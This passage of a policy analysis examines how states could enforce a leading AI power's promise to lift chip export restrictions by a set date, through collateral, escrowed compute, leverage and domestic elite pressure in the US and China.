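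Those states still have customers, so they could tax the leading state's AI services, keep its companies out of government contracts, or buy from China instead. Each might impose a loss of only half a unit, too little to deter a leading state that gains 5 from delay, but all twenty together would impose a loss of 10. The leading state could then offer chips to eleven of them on condition that they drop their measures, which would cut its loss to 4.5, less than it gains from delay. If supplying the eleven did little to reduce its lead, it could go on refusing the rest. To prevent this, the beneficiary states could agree at the outset that none will lift its measures until all have received their chips.

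The other states can also threaten to stop complying. A leading state that says AI is still too dangerous would find it hard to ignore twenty more countries training frontier models. If its fear is sincere, it should be willing to offer quite a lot for two more years of restraint. The threat is weaker if the leading state only wants to keep its lead, because it knows the others are ten years behind and short of chips.

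This leverage is greatest in the early years, when the beneficiary states still have their engineers and the leading state stands to lose the most years of their restraint. If the limits on their chip purchases rose every year, following the canal example, they could suspend their restraint whenever an increase did not happen. The agreement would have to allow this explicitly, so that the leading state could not cite the suspension as a breach.

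A more ambitious idea is to give every signatory a key to the others' AI infrastructure. Finke mentioned proposals that would let states halt each other's AI development by withholding their keys. A beneficiary state could then shut down the leading state's data centres the day after a missed end date, whatever voters or other governments thought. The leading state would be reluctant to give twenty countries that power, since any of them might also use it in an unrelated dispute.

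### Collateral that the leading state would forfeit

The escrow mentioned earlier would spare foreign governments from agreeing on a punishment. Patell and Guest class it as a reducible cost, which a state pays at the start and can recover through its later behaviour. Someone only has to decide that the state has broken its promise and refuse to return the deposit.

The deposit has to exceed the gain from a breach by enough to allow for the chance that the holder gives in and returns it. If the holder is 60 percent likely to keep the deposit, it must be worth more than 11 points to produce the penalty of 6.6 in the earlier example.

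Patell and Guest were unsure when the United States should get its deposit back, because it could wait for the money and then break its promise. A sunset makes the timing easier to choose, since the holder can return the deposit once the chips have arrived. But the leading state could still grant the licences in December, collect its deposit and revoke them in January. The holder should therefore return the deposit in instalments over several years of normal trade.

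They suggested computing power as collateral. The United States could keep many AI chips in a country it has little control over and use them remotely. If it broke its promise, the host could seize or destroy them. In a sunset bargain, the host could give the chips to the beneficiary states, which would then receive some of what they were owed.

Chips lose value quickly, and one installed in 2026 would be worth very little by 2036. The leading state would have to keep replacing the deposited chips, and a government planning to break the promise could stop doing so. To prevent this, the agreement could set the deposit as a share of the leading state's total computing power and require regular inspections. The chips should also be held in a third country, because putting advanced chips in the beneficiary states before the end date would defeat the purpose of the restriction.

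The leading state might also try to take its deposit back. Patell and Guest worried that a United States with powerful AI could do this by force, and suggested that the holder should be ready to destroy the assets as soon as it saw a breach. In a dispute over chip licences, the leading state would more likely threaten the host with tariffs or the loss of military protection. The host would need to withstand that pressure, which few countries can do.

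Someone also has to decide whether a breach has happened. If the text is as unclear as China's WTO clause, the holder could spend years hearing legal arguments while the restriction stayed in force. The agreement could make the decision easier by stating how many chips the leading state must deliver, and by when.

The deposit also has to stay large enough to matter if AI makes the leading state far richer. The state could add to it as its economy grows, or include things that AI cannot make more abundant, such as prized historical artefacts. But Patell and Guest thought it very unlikely that the United States would currently accept such an arrangement. Beneficiary states could still learn something from a refusal, because a government that intends to keep its promise gives up only the use of the assets for a time, while one that intends to break it would lose them for good. However, a sincere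 president might also refuse, for fear that a successor would break the promise and forfeit the deposit.

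## Whether officials, legislators and experts will enforce the promise

A president who expects voters to ignore or even welcome a broken end date may still worry about how a few hundred people in the capital will react. The trade official who drafted the clause knows what it requires. Senators who voted for the agreement may still be in office, and diplomats who want another agreement will hear about the breach whenever they meet their foreign counterparts. These people follow clauses that voters have never heard of, and some keep their jobs under several presidents. They may also object more strongly to a breach than voters do, since Tomz found that politically active citizens reacted especially strongly to an empty threat.

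If these elite audiences punished the president, low attention among voters would matter much less. Their penalty is E in the earlier condition for keeping the promise, and it had to exceed 6.6 points when voters were on balance pleased by the breach and foreign governments did nothing.

### What elites can do to a president

The political scientist Elizabeth Saunders argued that a small number of elites are often the main audience for an American president's decisions about war. In *War and the Inner Circle* (2015), she defined elites as people who have some access to government decisions and information, and whom others regard as authorities on their subject. Stanford FSI's *The Insiders' Game* (2024), a summary of her later book, describes elites as the main constraint on such decisions, ahead of the public.

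Legislators can block a bill the president wants, investigate the administration in hearings, or hold up its nominees. Often they don't have to, because a president who expects opposition will bargain first. Officials can carry out a policy slowly, leak documents, testify against it or resign. Party leaders can withdraw their support. Any of them can also alert voters, who mostly learn about foreign policy from politicians and officials they trust. Saunders expected criticism from the president's own party or administration to do the most damage, because it is surprising.

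These methods have changed American policy before. After Ronald Reagan sent marines to Lebanon in 1982, the State Department and the White House wanted deeper involvement, but the Defense Department resisted. After a bombing killed 241 American military personnel in Beirut, Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger apparently failed to carry out Reagan's orders to loosen the rules on using force, according to *Shaping National Security Decisions* (Karlin 2026). Reagan withdrew the marines in early 1984.

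Elites can also punish a president on an unrelated issue. Lyndon Johnson feared that hawks in Congress would sabotage his domestic programme, the Great Society, if he let South Vietnam fall. A senator who wanted the government to lift chip restrictions on time could threaten the president's budget in the same way.

Suppose the budget bill is worth 20 points to the president and will pass the Senate if no more than two senators from the president's party vote against it. Three of them say they will do so unless the government grants the licences. If there is a 40 percent chance that they mean it, the president loses an average of 8 points by breaking the promise, which is more than the 6.6 needed to enforce it. But the president only has to win back one of the three. If the president can do that with a naval contract for the senator's state, and loses only one point by awarding it, E falls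 from 8 to 1, which is too low to enforce the promise.

A president cannot buy off millions of voters this way. Saunders therefore thought that the influence of elites might make it harder for democracies to generate audience costs, even though elites are more attentive than voters. The bargaining also happens largely in private, so a beneficiary state might have to guess from small signs who had promised what to whom.

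Presidents can also limit what elites know. Johnson's defense secretary, Robert McNamara, restricted the military chiefs' testimony to Congress. Johnson himself asked American officials in Saigon for options on sending ground troops, then three weeks later, in January 1965, assured legislators that the Vietnamese would have to do the fighting. A president who claimed in 2036 that AI was still too dangerous to share could probably cite secret test results that a sceptical senator might have no way to check.

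### Officials who avoid promises they may not keep

An experiment on trade provides some evidence that policy elites care about broken promises. For *No False Promises* (2017), Emilie Hafner-Burton, Brad LeVeck and David Victor recruited 95 Americans who had worked in government, business or interest groups for an average of 22 years. They included former members of Congress and senior trade negotiators.

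Each participant read about a trade agreement and said how likely they would be to sign it, choosing one of five ranges from 0–20 percent to 81–100 percent. In one randomly assigned version, an independent body would promptly punish any country that broke the rules, taking away some of its benefits. The other version had no formal punishment. The researchers then told all participants that the United States had a 50 percent chance of being unable to meet its obligations, and asked again how likely they would be to sign.

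After the warning, the average answer fell by 0.74 on the five-point scale, or about 15 percentage points. The share who put their chance of signing above 60 percent fell from just over six in ten to fewer than four in ten.

Formal punishment increased the drop by only about 3 points, which could be due to chance. Hafner-Burton and colleagues concluded that something else was putting people off, most plausibly damage to their country's reputation or informal retaliation by other states. That is encouraging for a beneficiary state, which may not be able to get a formal enforcement body into the agreement.

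The researchers also measured patience by offering each person twenty choices between $100 within thirty days and a larger sum within sixty. The warning reduced willingness to sign by about 11 points more among the most patient people than among the least patient, even after the researchers accounted for each person's dislike of risk. This makes sense if people were thinking about reputation, because a bad reputation does harm over many years. But the researchers could not assign patience at random, so they treated the link as tentative.

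The experiment may overstate the effect because, before asking the second time, the researchers reminded everyone that failing to comply could hurt the country's credibility. A negotiator at the end of a long summit might not think of that, or might be under pressure from a president who wants to sign an agreement.

A more important limitation for a beneficiary state is that the effect occurs when the agreement is signed. Nobody in the experiment judged a president who had broken a promise, so the results don't show that anyone would hold a hearing or resign over a missed end date. They do suggest that a signature is some evidence of what the negotiators expect, which partly answers the earlier worry that a president with nothing at stake would sign whether or not the country was likely to comply.

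The signature may be only weak evidence that the leading state will keep its promise. Using the middle of each range, the average chance of signing was about 64 percent before the warning and 49 percent after it. Suppose a beneficiary state thinks the leading state's negotiators are equally likely to expect compliance or to see a 50 percent risk of default. At those rates, a signature should raise its estimate of the chance that they expect compliance from 50 to about 57 percent. If compliance is 90 percent likely when they expect it and 50 percent likely when they don't, the estimated chance of compliance rises only from 70 to about 73 percent. Even negotiators who expect compliance may be wrong about what a different government will do ten years later.

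### Whether Chinese officials could punish their leader

Chinese voters cannot remove their president, so if China were the leading state, a domestic penalty for breaking the promise would have to come mainly from inside the Communist Party. Weeks argued that this can work in an autocracy if officials can coordinate against the leader and foreigners can see this.

Officials who want to remove a leader can find out whether enough others would join them only by asking around, which is dangerous if the leader controls the secret police. Officials who owe their jobs to the leader also have less to gain from a change of leader. The plotters who removed the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev in 1964 first secured the support of the KGB, the secret police, which Khrushchev did not personally control. Nearly all the top officials kept their posts afterwards.

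Weeks tested the theory on military disputes between 1946 and 1999 by measuring how often the target of a threat or use of force responded with military action. After accounting for factors such as military strength, the estimated chance of a military response was about 27 percent when the challenger was a democracy or a single-party state, and 48 percent when it was a personalist regime, in which the leader controls the security services and top appointments. Foreign governments apparently took threats from single-party states as seriously as those from democracies, and took threats from personalist regimes less seriously. The data are about threats, but a leader whom nobody can remove has just as little to fear from breaking a promise.

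China looks more like a personalist regime than it did twenty years ago. *Why Xi Jinping Is Purging China's Top Leaders* (Nye, 2026) describes a shift from an oligarchy, in which senior figures struck private bargains and mostly left each other alone, to a system of absolute obedience. An article in China Leadership Monitor also describes a change from oligarchy to one-man rule. Xi has purged three sitting members of the Politburo, the party's top decision-making body, in a single term.

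The purges have continued. In October 2026, a party meeting endorsed the expulsion of 33 people, according to *China's Communist Party pledges tighter discipline ahead of 2027 congress* (Loo, 2026). One scholar estimated that the party had expelled about a fifth of the full members of its Central Committee. Only Xi and one general remained active on the seven-member commission that runs the armed forces, which *Assessing Xi's Unprecedented Purges of China's Military* (Fravel, 2026) had already called "organizationally decapitated" in February. An official who wanted to punish Xi for breaking a promise to foreigners would have trouble finding allies and might be purged for trying.

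Foreigners also disagree about what the purges mean. Shanaz (2026) reported one analysis that they showed Xi was weak and had been forced to sack his own protégés. Nye thought outsiders had misread the purges. Many had seen General Zhang Youxia as a counterweight to Xi, until Xi purged him too. A beneficiary state that saw Zhang this way would have overestimated how far Chinese elites could hold Xi to his word. So foreigners can struggle to tell whether a leader can be punished, even one who has been in power for over a decade.

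Another article in China Leadership Monitor argues that Xi can remove powerful subordinates but still cannot make the bureaucracy do as he asks. Anthony Saich, a China scholar at Harvard, told Loo that local officials often do nothing or pretend to comply. Officials therefore have some power to obstruct Xi, but little to make him keep a promise. Their inaction could even hurt a beneficiary state if Xi ordered them to issue chip licences and they decided it was safer to approve none.

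By 2036, Xi may have left power. A more collective leadership would have a better chance of punishing a leader who broke the promise, but Nye expected a power struggle whose winner would seek legitimacy by repudiating Xi's legacy. The winner could easily abandon an unpopular promise to foreigners as part of that legacy.

The United States may be moving in the same direction. *A New Era of Strongman Rulers Is Upon Us* (Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright, 2025) described both Trump and Xi as unchecked by domestic or institutional constraints. This seems too strong for Trump, who still needs Congress to pass a budget and cannot be elected president again. But a beneficiary state should not assume that American officials in 2036 will be as free to resist their president as Weinberger was.

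### Why officials may prefer delay

Elites who could punish the president for breaking the promise may not want to, because many of them would rather keep the restriction. A security official who approves a chip shipment may have to explain it to Congress if somebody uses the chips to build a weapon, while an official who delays the shipment for another year risks little more than a complaint from an embassy. If the evidence about AI is ambiguous, keeping the restriction is the safer choice for the official, even if the country promised to lift it.

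Legislators have their own reasons to delay if the beneficiary is a rival. Mathew Burrows, who spent 28 years as a CIA analyst, wrote in the same roundtable as Karlin that members of Congress now compete to be harshest on China. In 2022, the Democratic chair and the senior Republican on the Senate Foreign Relations Committee cosponsored a bill that offered Taiwan billions of dollars in defence funds and prepared sanctions against China. Members who prefer a milder policy worry about looking weak or un-American.

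Those examples concern Taiwan, but the politics of chips looks similar. Legislators could use the oversight powers in the AI OVERWATCH Act, described earlier, to make a president keep a promise to China, but the bill's supporters mostly want to stop chips from reaching China.

E can therefore be negative. If three senators can threaten the budget to make a president lift a restriction, three others can do the same to make the president keep it. If the restriction is against China, the group that wants to keep it would probably be larger.

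Kenya or Chile would arouse less hostility, but also less interest. A senator can ask a president for only so many favours and will probably use them on something voters at home want. At best, most legislators may just not object when a small beneficiary state is granted its licences.

Party loyalty limits the influence of elites who do object. Members of the party that signed the agreement would criticise a president from the other party anyway, so voters learn little from their complaints. Members of the president's own party would be more persuasive but would risk more by objecting. In October 2017, Defense Secretary Jim Mattis told senators that staying in the Iran nuclear deal was in the national interest. Trump left the deal seven months later. Mattis stayed in office until the end of 2018, resigning after Trump decided to withdraw troops from Syria.

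Resigning over a broken promise requires personal sacrifice, and most officials who disagree with a president stay. Secretary of State Colin Powell raised concerns about invading Iraq without success, then endorsed the invasion when George W. Bush asked him to in January 2003. In 2009, Barack Obama compromised with the military over how many troops to send to Afghanistan, then made every senior adviser read the strategy and agree to it. He told them to object then or support it wholeheartedly, according to Saunders's account, which Karlin quotes. A president who planned to ignore an end date could use the same method to silence critics in the cabinet before the date arrived.

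Many of the people who care most about the agreement will also have left. If 15 percent of the remaining officials who worked on it leave each year, only about 20 percent will still be there after ten years. Political appointees leave faster, usually when the presidency changes hands. Former negotiators can still write articles and testify to Congress, but they can no longer slow a new rule or threaten to resign.

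### Who has both the motive and the power

The beneficiary states' best ally is probably a legislator from the president's party whose constituency has chip factories. The factories' owners want foreign customers, so the legislator can defend the promise as a way to protect local jobs without sounding generous to foreigners. If the president also needs the legislator's vote, the threat to withhold it is credible. The legislator will also be harder to buy off with a naval contract, because the owners and their workers will still be asking for the licences next year.

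Chipmakers' interest in seeing the restriction end depends on the market. By 2036, they may have more orders at home than they can fill, or the beneficiary states may be too small to matter to them. The twenty states could strengthen that interest by agreeing in advance to place large orders for delivery soon after the end date. Chipmakers would earn nothing from these orders unless the government lifted the restriction.

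Under a common ceiling on training runs, the leading state's own AI companies would also want the promised end date enforced. They are richer than most chip customers and already lobby in the capital. But if they have become unpopular, a legislator who helps them may lose votes at the next election.

Trade officials and diplomats have the clearest professional reason to honour the date, because they will have to ask foreigners to believe their next promise. How much they can help enforce it depends on who has to act. If the restriction ends automatically, they can work slowly on any replacement or warn that the replacement will not survive in court. If it ends only when the government issues licences, security officials who want to keep it can use the same delaying tactics.

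Military leaders usually have enough influence to be heard but no motive to object to a breach. They could have one if a beneficiary state hosts an American base, because the Defense Department would have a reason to worry about losing it. A president would find it harder to dismiss a general's warning that the breach was endangering the base than a diplomat's complaint about credibility.

Independent experts have little formal power, but they can make the president's excuse more or less believable. If respected researchers publicly disputed the new evidence of danger, voters might punish a breach that they would otherwise forgive. Researchers could dispute the evidence only if they had seen it, so a beneficiary state should ask that the agreement give independent testers access to the leading state's models before the end date.

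The agreement could ask each new president to endorse the end date and also require a senior official to certify to the legislature every year that the government still intends to lift the restriction on time. The experiment by Hafner-Burton and colleagues suggests that officials who doubted the promise would be reluctant to certify this, so a refusal would warn the beneficiary states early.
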